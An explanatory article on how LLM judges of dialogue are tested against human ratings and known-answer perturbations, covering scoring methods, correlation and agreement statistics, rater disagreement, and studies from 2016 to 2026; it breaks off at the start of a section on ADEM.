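# How reliable are language models as judges of dialogue, and how are the judges themselves tested?

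## What does an LLM judge of dialogue do, and what does it mean to test one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots run on LLMs, and their developers need to know whether a new version converses better than the old one. People can read and rate the conversations, but that is slow and costly, so developers often use a second LLM, called an LLM judge. They show it the conversation, describe what counts as good and ask for a score. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how people use these verdicts to compare models, label training data and choose among candidate answers. A judge's errors can therefore affect the systems themselves as well as their scores. Testing the judge is called meta-evaluation.

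### One remark, many good replies

Automatic scoring of dialogue is older than LLM judges, and its history explains why developers wanted an alternative. Dialogue researchers at first borrowed their scores from machine translation, especially BLEU. BLEU is a reference-based score, which means it compares a candidate text with a reference answer written by a person. It calculates the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty if the candidate is too short. This method suits translation tolerably well because two good translations of a sentence tend to share much of their wording.

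Two good replies to the same remark may have no words in common. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. Two friends are planning an evening, and one suggests a film. In the reference reply, the other friend turns the idea down and wants to do something active. The chatbot's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Either reply would be reasonable, but the chatbot's gets a BLEU score of 0 because BLEU measures word overlap with the reference.

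To find out how much this matters, the same researchers asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. There were five replies to each of 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical-help chat about the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with everyone else's, then compared the remaining ratings with the automatic scores by correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together on a scale from -1 to 1. The usual four-word version of BLEU reached 0.34 on Twitter. On Ubuntu it reached 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with only a hundred replies. The ratings of one random half of the volunteers correlated with those of the other half at about 0.95, so the volunteers largely agreed about the replies, and BLEU mostly failed to reflect their judgments.

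Even the correlation of 0.34 overstates how well BLEU agreed with human judgement. Only four replies had a BLEU score above one billionth, and the correlation came from a smoothing constant that gives a little credit for shared single words and word pairs. Scores that compare word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, did no better. Yet these embedding scores had looked sound before they were compared with human judgements. They separated stronger chatbots from weaker ones with narrow error bars, and a researcher who never consulted any people could have published the ranking. Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers should not evaluate a new task with a metric until they have shown that it correlates with human judgement on that task.

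Word overlap is also easy to cheat. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) joined the ten most common tokens in a dataset of conversations (a full stop, "i", "the" and so on) into one string and used it as the reply to everything. The string scored 25.6 on F-1, an overlap score that balances how much of the candidate occurs in the reference against how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. A model trained on the task scored 3.6 points lower.

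Collecting several references per conversation helps somewhat, but nobody can write down every acceptable reply. The alternative is reference-free scoring, which uses only the conversation. An early example, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), measured how likely a chatbot was to answer a given reply with a remark such as "That is really interesting!" and treated a higher likelihood as a sign that the reply was interesting. Other researchers trained models to predict human ratings, though one of these, ADEM, still needed a reference alongside the conversation. Once LLMs could follow instructions, researchers could simply ask them to rate a reply.

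References are still useful in some cases, because some points in a conversation allow fewer good replies than others. *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes open-ended contexts, where many different replies are good, from closed-ended ones, where only one meaning is correct. "What do you think of Tokyo?" is open-ended, while a question about the hometown of the film director Wim Wenders is closed-ended. The answer is Düsseldorf, so a fluent, friendly reply that names Munich is wrong. A reference-free judge can catch the error only if its prompt contains the fact or the model learned it in training.

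### From conversation to verdict

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, published a prompt for judging dialogue that shows the usual parts. It begins by saying what the material is: a conversation between two people, one possible reply for the next turn, and a fact that the reply is about. It then names a single quality, engagingness, and says what each score means. A 1 is for a generic and dull reply, a 2 for one that is somewhat interesting (an opinion, say), and a 3 for one that is very interesting or presents an interesting fact. Next come the steps to follow, beginning with an instruction to read everything carefully. The G-Eval method has the LLM write such steps for itself from the description of the task. After that come the conversation, the fact and the reply, and finally a form with the word "Engagingness" and a blank after it, so that the natural next token is a number.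 (One of the steps asks for a brief explanation, while the form accepts scores only. Published prompts are often a bit untidy in this way.)

In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the arrangement is

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where *x* is the item to judge, *C* is the prompt around it, ⊕ joins the two, and the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ comes out of the model's probabilities for the text that follows. The arrow hides a practical step. If the judge answers in free text, some program has to find the verdict in it, and "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing but do not match the same pattern. Developers handle this by fixing the form of the last sentence, or by blocking every token that would break a required format. Where they do neither, a parsing rule can misread an answer and record a wrong score without anyone noticing.

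An LLM judge can be given a reference answer to compare a response against. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), the prompt includes a reference answer, and the judge scores the response from 0 to 4 by how well it agrees with that answer. Judges of dialogue, however, are usually not given a reference.

Judges most often score fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency, which Liu, Feng and colleagues define roughly as follows. A fluent reply is grammatical and reads smoothly. A coherent one follows logically from what came before, and a relevant one bears on the topic, question or situation at hand. A consistent reply contradicts neither the earlier conversation nor the facts, including common knowledge from outside the conversation. A judge can score fluency from the reply alone, but it needs the conversation to score coherence and relevance,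 and it may need information that appears nowhere in the prompt to score consistency. The names are not standard across the field, so the definition in the prompt matters more than the label. For example, what G-Eval scores as engagingness is labelled "interesting" in the USR ratings that it uses for comparison.

A judge can score a single reply (turn-level judging) or a whole conversation (dialogue-level judging). For their DialoGPT study, Mehri and Eskenazi had people rate eight qualities at turn level, such as whether a reply was specific or had misunderstood the conversation, and ten at dialogue level. Some of the ten have no meaning for a single reply, such as whether the system recovers from its errors, varies its responses or goes into any depth. The human ratings they collected show why both levels are necessary. Individual replies by Meena, a Google chatbot of the time, got a higher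 average than replies written by people, 4.19 against 3.85 out of 5. For whole conversations, where a dull reply can be the right one, people scored higher than Meena, 4.60 against 4.11.

A judge may also score one item by itself, which is pointwise judging, or see two items together, which is pairwise judging. A pairwise judge may name the better reply or score both. Some prompts force a choice, some allow a tie, and some have separate answers for "both good" and "both bad", which is useful because the better of two replies may still be poor. Pairwise judging can require many comparisons, since ranking ten systems against each other takes 45 pairings for every conversation. A verdict can also depend on which reply comes first, so a common precaution is to run each pair in both orders, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) do in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.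 Swapping the order does not correct a preference for longer replies.

### Direct and weighted scores

When an LLM reaches the blank in the form, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Direct scoring keeps only the most likely number, or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, and discards the rest of the distribution.

Here is an invented example. One speaker complains of a dry throat, and the other suggests going for a drink and asks what they would like. One candidate reply is "A cold lemonade would be perfect" and another is "Anything will do". The judge rates relevance from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

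| Reply | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Direct score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
| Anything | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.55 |

On the direct score the replies tie. The weighted score multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_{v=1}^{5} P(v)\cdot v$$

For the lemonade reply, the weighted score is 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.20. For the other reply, it is 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.55. The judge's most probable score was 4 in both cases, but the next most probable was 5 for the lemonade reply and 3 for the other, and the weighted score reflects that difference.

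Liu, Iter and colleagues adopted this formula for G-Eval because the models' direct scores clustered on one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and were mostly whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. The same idea works for longer scales and yes/no questions. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to scores from 0 to 100, where a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 give a score of 34. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and treats the verdict alone as a less informative, one-bit version of that figure.

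The model usually assigns a little probability to tokens that are not scores. The version of the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides by the total probability of the five scores, so that their shares add up to 1. Without that step, a judge that put only 90% of its probability on the five scores would give the lemonade reply 3.78 instead of 4.20, and the reply would look worse because of formatting.

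Some commercial services also hide the probabilities or reveal them only for the 20 likeliest tokens. Twenty are enough for a five-point scale but can leave out the less likely scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Because GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time, G-Eval ran it 20 times with random sampling and counted how often each score came up. This costs more and adds noise. For the lemonade reply, an average over 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.13, so a difference of a tenth of a point between replies means little.

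Asking the judge to reason before it scores also interferes with weighting. Wang and colleagues point out that the score then follows from the conclusion the judge has already reached in its written reasoning. The probabilities concentrate on one score, so the weighted score ends up close to the direct one. A finer score is also not necessarily more accurate. It breaks ties correctly only if the probability assigned to the other scores is related to quality, which has to be tested.

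### Two kinds of test

In one kind of meta-evaluation, researchers collect human ratings for a set of replies or conversations, run the judge on the same set and calculate how well it agrees with the human ratings. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the typical procedure, alongside checks for bias and robustness.

The other kind uses items for which the right verdict is known in advance. Researchers usually make these items by applying a perturbation to a sound reply, which is a controlled change that makes the reply worse in one known way. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) start from a conversation like the one above, where the original reply is that the speaker was thinking of getting a soda. They reverse the order of the words, remove everything except the nouns, or replace the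 reply with a repeat of the question it should answer. The original is clearly better than any of these, so nobody needs to rate them. Liu, Feng and colleagues change the meaning but keep the reply fluent. For a video that shows one person, they add "not" to the reply so that it says there is "not only one person". A collection of such examples is called an adversarial test set if the right verdicts are known and a weak judge is likely to miss the flaws.

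The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the judge fails to score the original above its damaged version. Vasselli and colleagues use "success rate" for the opposite, the share of cases in which the original does score higher, so a perfect judge gets 1 on their measure and an attack success rate of 0. Under either definition a tie counts against the judge, which puts direct scores at some disadvantage.

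Each kind of test makes up for a weakness of the other. A comparison with human ratings is only as reliable as those ratings, and it covers only the replies that the chosen systems happened to produce. If few of those replies are disastrous, the comparison provides little evidence of how the judge handles such replies. Known-answer tests avoid both problems but cover only the flaws that their designers thought to include.

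### The measures

Three sorts of correlation turn up in this literature. Pearson's *r* asks how close the paired scores lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the *x*'s are the human ratings, the *y*'s are the judge's scores, and a bar marks an average. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it asks only whether the order matches. Kendall's τ goes through every pair of items, counts the pairs that both sides put in the same order and those they put in opposite orders, and divides the difference by the total number of pairs. The following scores are invented.

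| | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Reply 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Reply 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Reply 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Pearson | | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Spearman | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall | | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Judge A puts replies 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Judge B gets the order right but gives the first three replies nearly the same score, which lowers its Pearson correlation but not its Spearman correlation. Researchers have long disagreed about which of the two to use; *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) notes a drift towards Pearson since 2014. That paper also follows the common practice of averaging several people's ratings of a reply before correlating them with the judge's scores. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so a judge will usually correlate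 better with the average than with any one rater.

Ties can inflate Kendall's τ. Suppose Judge A gave only direct scores, and they came out as 3, 3, 3 and 4. Three of the six pairs are now tied. The widely used version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties is 0.71, up from 0.67 when Judge A ranked those three pairs and got two of them right. Spearman's correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Liu, Iter and colleagues warn that a judge that gives many ties can get a misleadingly high Kendall figure.

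Judge C scores every reply one point too high, yet all three correlations are perfect. This bias may not matter for ranking systems, but it matters a great deal if a developer plans to release any system that averages above 4. Correlation cannot detect the bias, so testers need a measure of agreement. The simplest is the percentage of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. For pairwise judging, the equivalent is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the reply that people preferred, often with half a point for a tie.

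Raw agreement has its own flaw, which is that guessing produces some of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each side kept its own mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Judge C never gives the same score as the people, so its kappa is below zero, at -0.23. That seems harsh for a judge that is always close, and the reason is that plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Mehri and Eskenazi preferred correlation for their USR ratings on these grounds. A weighted form of kappa gives credit for near misses. So can Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with more than two raters and with missing ratings:

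$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If disagreement means squared distance on the scale, Judge C gets an alpha of 0.71. So the same four pairs of numbers yield 1.00, 0.71 or -0.23, and a report that a judge "agrees well with humans" means little until it says on which measure.

When a judge labels each reply as flawed or sound, it is useful to measure both how often it misses real flaws and how often it flags sound replies. Suppose people find flaws in 20 of 100 replies, and the judge flags 15 of those 20 along with 10 of the 80 sound ones. Its sensitivity, the share of real flaws it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of sound replies it passes, is 70/80, or 87.5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 15/25, or 60%. Raw agreement is 85% and kappa is 0.57. A useless judge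 that passed every reply would still agree with people on 80% of them, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be 0.

Precision depends on how common flaws are, and they are usually far more common in test sets than in ordinary conversations. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is run on 2,000 replies of which 40 are flawed, it flags 30 of the flawed replies and 245 sound ones. Its precision drops from 60% to 11%.

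## How closely do current judges agree with people, and are human ratings a sound standard?

Several studies from 2026 report judges that agree with people closely enough to replace them on some tasks. The highest agreement figures come from *MultiTalk* (2026), which studies speech models that join meetings and other group conversations. *MultiTalk* used real recordings in English and Chinese and had a speech model play one of the participants. The model's replies were inserted into the transcript, and an LLM judge scored them on general qualities such as clarity and relevance, on skills specific to group conversation, such as keeping track of who said what, and on how well the model filled its role in the meeting.

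As a check, people scored 100 of these samples, 20 from each of five speech models. Scores from one judge, Gemma-4-31B, had Spearman correlations with the human scores of 0.845 to 0.888 on the three groups of qualities and 0.898 on the final score. Correlations for a second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, ranged from 0.734 to 0.846. Ten years earlier, BLEU's correlation with human scores on Twitter replies was 0.34.

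The choice of speech models probably made the ranking easier. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, the five models' averages ranged from 2.5 to 13.2, while the people in the original recordings averaged 68.7. In Chinese, two of the models could barely hold a conversation and averaged below 0.4, while two others averaged above 16. A judge can achieve a fairly high correlation by distinguishing models that speak the language from models that don't. Ranking five competent models would be harder, and these 100 samples provide little evidence of how well the same judge would do it.

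Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, tested agents, which are LLMs that can act as well as talk, in this case by calling online services. Each conversation opens with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" will take place, and continues with two follow-up requests from a simulated user. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, assessed whether the agent had fully met the user's need on each request. It also rated the whole conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, each on a five-level scale.

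Cohen's kappa between the judge and people was 0.68 for success and 0.53 for quality. The quality figure is a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of one level counts a sixteenth as much as a gap of four. The judge matched people less well on quality than on success, even with this smaller penalty for near misses.

Agreement can be higher still when the question is narrower. In *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), coding agents fix real software faults by talking to a simulated user. GPT-5-mini judged whether each agent message asked the user for information, and its answers agreed with human annotation at a kappa of 0.87. Kappas from different datasets are not strictly comparable, because they depend on how common each correct answer is. Still, it makes sense that people and judges agree most on whether a message asks for information,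 less on whether somebody got what they needed, and least on how good the conversation was.

### When the raters disagree

People also disagree with each other about how good a conversation is, which limits what comparing a judge with them can show. The largest body of evidence is UPHELD, a dataset from Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. The researchers hired professional writers to compose everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a novice through a recipe. At each turn, they hid the writer's next line and had a language model write a replacement. Five annotators then rated how closely the replacement matched the original in content, on a five-point scale, and in style, on a three-point scale. They also judged whether it was a reasonable way to continue.

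Subasic and colleagues collected about 30,700 sets of five labels. The average kappa between annotators was 0.33, and all five gave the same score on only about a quarter of the items. They grouped the items by how many annotators had chosen the most common score, then measured how often an LLM judge gave that score.

| Annotators who chose the winning score | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
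|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four of five | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 63% | 93% |

Both the judge and scores that don't use an LLM did much better on items where people agreed. For example, ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, had a correlation of 0.33 with people's content ratings over all items and 0.68 over the unanimous ones. Unanimous items are evidently easier for any method. Some were easy by design, because the researchers had mixed in random replies and simple rewordings of the original line, and annotators agreed most about these.

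Much of the gap between the two columns is arithmetic. A judge that guesses evenly among five scores is right 20% of the time, and one that guesses between yes and no is right 50% of the time. Correcting for guessing in the same way as kappa leaves 0.18, 0.23 and 0.54 for the three rows on the five-point scale, and 0.51, 0.60 and 0.86 for yes or no. The gap narrows on the unanimous items but does not close. (The correction is also a little generous to the yes/no judge. If most replies deserve a "no", a judge that always answers "no" will beat 50%.)

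Near misses probably explain much of the remainder. If people give a reply 5 and the judge gives it 4, that counts as an error on the five-point scale, but not when the question is only whether the two lines have the same content, because both scores then mean "yes". A developer who switches from five points to two will therefore see accuracy jump even if the judge has not improved, and will no longer be able to tell a good reply from an excellent one.

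The annotators' instructions capped the content score at 3 if the replacement contained everything in the original and added more. Annotators also had to give a 3 to anything unreadable. Under the second rule, a garbled reply scores higher than a clear one with different content, so a judge that sensibly marked the garbled reply down would agree less with people. The judge's prompt contained neither rule. When Subasic and colleagues gave the judge the annotators' instructions, its correlation with the content ratings fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36, so the mismatch does not explain the judge's weak results.

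Those content ratings measure how similar a line is to another, which is probably why a simpler method did better on them than the judge. That method turns each whole line into a single embedding and calculates how similar the two embeddings are. Its scores correlated with the content ratings at 0.58. The label closest to quality is whether a reply was a reasonable continuation, and no version of the judge correlated with that above 0.13. Annotators accepted well over 80% of the replies from every real model, so there was very little variation for any judge to predict.

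*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) studies staged consultations, in which medical students practise on someone playing a patient, and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge how natural, fluent and coherent the dialogues are. To check its judgements, six people without medical training rated 12 dialogues, two people to each, but the raters barely agreed with each other.

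The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure how closely the raters agreed. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between dialogues. A value of 1 means the two raters always gave the same rating, and 0 means two ratings of one dialogue were no more alike than ratings of different dialogues. The estimate can fall below zero in small samples.

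| Quality | ICC between raters | Judge against their mean, Pearson | Judge against their mean, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.131 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | -0.134 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | -0.040 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

If the ICC describes a single rater, then the highest correlation to expect with the mean of two raters, even from a judge that knew the true quality of every dialogue, is

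$$r_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+\mathrm{ICC}}}$$

For naturalness, the ceiling is 0.48. A score of 0.08 is still poor, but it is much closer to the ceiling than it looks. For fluency and coherence, the ICC is below zero, so on this evidence the mean ratings reflect no agreement among raters that a judge could match.

The Pearson correlation of 0.76 for coherence probably means very little. With only 12 dialogues, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.93. The Spearman correlation on the same dialogues is only 0.45, which suggests that one or two unusual dialogues produced much of the result. A developer who saw only the 0.76 would conclude that the judge assesses coherence well, even though the two human raters could not agree on which dialogues were coherent.

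The same judge did better with a checklist. Each practice consultation comes with a list of things the student should do, such as asking about allergies, and the judge marked each item as done or not done. People can agree on items like these even when they disagree about whether a conversation flows naturally. On 67 recorded dialogues, the judge's totals agreed with human evaluators' totals at an ICC of 0.41. For consultations that involved only a patient, with no documents to interpret, the ICC was 0.85. These results fit the pattern in the agent studies, though Bonzi and colleagues treat them as preliminary.

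### How pooled ratings can flatter a judge

Researchers who test a judge against a pooled label, such as the mean or median of several people's ratings, often also report how closely those people agree with each other. If the judge agrees with the label more than the people agree with each other, the judge seems to have outperformed them.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains why that comparison is unfair. Its data come from software engineering and consist of 1,163 code summaries, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and 124 pieces of code rated for readability. None of this is dialogue, but the statistical problem affects any pooled ratings.

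In an invented example, each person's rating is the true quality of the item plus random error, and quality and error each have a variance of 1. There are six human raters and one judge, and the judge's errors have the same variance as theirs.

- Two raters correlate with each other at 1/2, or 0.50.
- The judge correlates with the mean of all six raters at $1/\sqrt{2 \times 7/6}$, or 0.65.
- One rater correlates with the mean of the other five at $1/\sqrt{2 \times 6/5}$, also 0.65.

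The judge is no better than any individual rater, but it scores 0.65 while the raters appear to score 0.50. The whole difference arises because only the judge is compared with the average rating, in which much of the raters' error cancels out. A fair comparison tests each rater against the pooled ratings of the others. He et al. call the difference that remains between judge and raters the matched gap. The judge still has a tiny advantage in this comparison because its target pools six ratings instead of five.

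Sorting items by disagreement, as the UPHELD researchers did, can mislead in another way. If three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3, so a judge that gives every item a 3 matches the pooled label. But when each person is compared with the median of the other two, the one who said 5 is compared with 2 and the one who said 1 is compared with 4, so both are off by three points. They look like poor raters because the researcher selected the items on which they disagreed. The judge's scores played no part in the selection, so the selection doesn't make the judge look worse in the same way.

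He and colleagues used two controls to test whether the judge's apparent advantage over people on contested items comes from how those items are selected. For commit messages, which had six raters, they used three raters to identify the contested items and the other three to measure agreement, then averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. They also put a human rater in the judge's place. If that person also appears to beat the other raters on contested items, the selection method is producing the advantage.

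On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed better than people at judging whether a summary covered the code's content, but a human put in the judge's place as a control showed the same advantage. On contested commit messages, GPT-4's apparent lead at judging how well a message explained the reason for a change shrank once the researchers used the matched comparison. Over all items, the best judge from each of the three original studies scored below the matched human baseline. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

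Contested items were also common. When six raters scored how well commit messages described the change, they all gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. Nearly half the messages fell into the group with the widest disagreement, where Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.24 and 0.40. An overall agreement figure averages these messages with the easy ones, so a judge could have a respectable overall figure while being close to useless on nearly half the messages.

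### What should the rating stand for?

Outside raters may agree that a conversation looks pleasant and still be wrong about whether the participants enjoyed it. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares judges with participants' own reports. It uses CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes and afterwards answered a long survey. The researchers calculated a success score for each of 1,636 conversations from participants' answers about enjoyment, feelings and the quality of the conversation.

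Four models rated each conversation from 0 to 10, working from the transcript or, where they could process sound, the audio. The best Spearman correlations were 0.32 for Phi-4-Multimodal with audio and 0.28 for Qwen3.5-27B with text. These figures use each model's best prompt, so they are on the high side. When the researchers paired each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful, these two judges scored the more successful one higher in over 90% of pairs. Across 1,000 pairs that were more ordinary, every judge got less than 70% right.

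Always choosing the longer transcript gave the right answer for 83.2% of the clear pairs and 61.3% of the ordinary ones. Strangers who are enjoying a conversation tend to keep talking, so a judge could achieve most of its apparent accuracy just by favoring length.

The low correlations show that a judge's opinion of an ordinary conversation is a weak guide to how the participants felt about it, but they do not necessarily mean that the judges read the conversations badly. More than nine in ten of the conversations fell in the middle band of success, where differences are small. Participants also draw on things that are not in the transcript, such as how their day had gone or whether they felt liked. The study did not have outside people judge the same recordings, so it cannot show whether a careful human listener would do much better than 0.32.

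Noisy human ratings are harder to blame for the judges' poor results on the same researchers' second dataset, which contains 200 phone-style calls. In each call, a person books a flight for two or moves one passenger to another date, speaking to one of four AI systems or to a human agent. Human raters compared calls in pairs, choosing which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human. Züfle and colleagues used a held-out comparison of the kind that He and colleagues recommend, and a held-out rater agreed with the others 84.2% of the time on the task and 86.7% on sounding human. The best judge reached 64.7% on the task, slightly below the 65.0% achieved by always choosing the shorter call. On sounding human, the best judge reached 67.2%. Most of the judges did no better than chance.

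These judges were all fairly small open models, with at most 30 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. But people found the distinctions easy, so disagreement among raters cannot explain the judges' failure. Longer conversations are usually better when strangers are chatting but worse when someone is calling to book a flight, so a judge that had learned to prefer longer conversations in general would look competent on the first dataset and make mistakes on the second.

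Züfle and colleagues also found that judges use the scale differently. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, consistently scores too low. Their remedy is to run every new judge on the same 32 conversations and rescale its scores:

$$t(c) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(c-\mu_m)$$

where *c* is the judge's score, $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on the 32 conversations, and $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are those of the participants' ratings. On a ten-point scale the participants' mean is 7.85 and their standard deviation 0.94. If a harsh judge averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, its 7 becomes 7.85 + 0.94 × 1, or 8.79. This makes the scores of different judges comparable, but it leaves the order of the conversations unchanged, so a judge with a Spearman correlation of 0.28 still has one of 0.28. On the flight calls the rescaling cut the average distance between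 the judges' overall score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. The judges then resembled each other much more closely, on calls that most of them could not tell apart.

The natural standard for an agent with a task is whether it completes the task. Gholami and colleagues had the same judge score both quality and success in 2,620 conversations for each of nine agents, and the agents rank very differently on the two scores.

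| Agent | Quality score | Rank | Requests fulfilled | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 1 | 56.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 2 | 69.6% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 3 | 67.5% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.740 | 4 | 64.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.709 | 5 | 61.0% | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.693 | 6 | 55.2% | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 7 | 67.9% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.683 | 8 | 60.9% | 6 |
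| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 9 | 57.0% | 7 |

The Spearman correlation between the agents' rankings by quality score and by success at fulfilling requests is 0.23. This estimate is fragile because there are only nine agents, and it rises to 0.64 when GPT-5.4-mini is excluded. It would therefore be too strong to say that quality scores are unrelated to success. Still, a developer who chose the agent with the highest quality score would have picked the one that came second to last at fulfilling requests.

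In one conversation, for example, the user asks about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone database returns an alphabetical list of brands that stops at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini politely explains that the list is incomplete and gives up, three times in a row. It scores 0.925 for quality, with full marks for consistency, relevance and correctness, because it never contradicts the database. Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the database is unreliable and describes the phone from its own knowledge. It fulfills all three requests but scores only 0.60 for quality. In 63 conversations, GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 for quality without fulfilling any request. It also made the fewest calls to online services, 3.6 per conversation, which raised its efficiency score.

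In the study by Gholami and colleagues, a judge decides what counts as success, and some of its verdicts are wrong. In one conversation, a user wanted to convert a meeting at 11:00 Central Time in late September to Pacific Time. The conversion service failed to apply daylight saving on the Pacific side and returned 8:00. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected this to 9:00, but the judge failed it because its instructions were to check answers against the service's output. The judge also sees only the part of the conversation that deals with the current request, so when Gemma 4 repeated a wallet balance it had looked up one request earlier, the judge wrongly concluded that the figures were invented. The researchers have not measured how much such errors affect the ranking.

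Conversations about coding can be scored without a judge, because a program can check the result. King and Flanigan count a conversation as successful only if the resulting code passes the tests for that software fault. They ran GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 500 faults with each of three agent designs. An LLM judge rated GPT-5-mini's conversations as more natural and coherent, but GPT-5 fixed more of the faults (53% against 49%, averaged over the three designs).

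## Why can a judge that matches human ratings still be unreliable?

A judge can match people's ratings on almost every reply and still miss every serious failure if such failures are rare in the test data. Suppose people rate 92 replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The 45 dull replies each get a 2, the 45 good ones each get a 4, and the two that are fluent and friendly but false each get a 1. An LLM judge gives the dull and good replies the same scores as people did, but gives both false replies a 4.

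The judge's sensitivity to falsehoods is zero, even though the Pearson correlation between its ratings and people's is about 0.91. Other measures of overall agreement would not reveal this problem either, since Spearman's correlation is also 0.91 and Cohen's kappa is 0.96.

A second judge gives every falsehood a 1 but misrates six ordinary replies, giving a 4 to three that people rated 2 and a 2 to three that people rated 4. The table shows how each judge's Pearson correlation with human ratings changes with the number of falsehoods in the test data.

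| Falsehoods among the replies | Judge that misses every falsehood | Judge that catches them but gets six ordinary replies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Each judge behaves the same way in every row. The ranking reverses only because the test data change. A developer whose test data included two falsehoods would choose the judge that cannot recognise falsehoods.

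A judge's correlation with human ratings therefore depends on which failures the test replies contain and how often. If one reply in a hundred is a falsehood of this kind, a random sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing none, and the first judge would then get a perfect score.

### ADEM and the reversed sentence

Dialogue researchers learned this from ADEM, a neural network that Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained to predict human ratings. They gathered 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, some from people and some from three chatbots, and paid crowd workers to rate each reply from 1 to 5. ADEM converts the conversation, a reference reply and the candidate reply into embeddings, written *c*, *r* and $\hat{r}$, and combines them:

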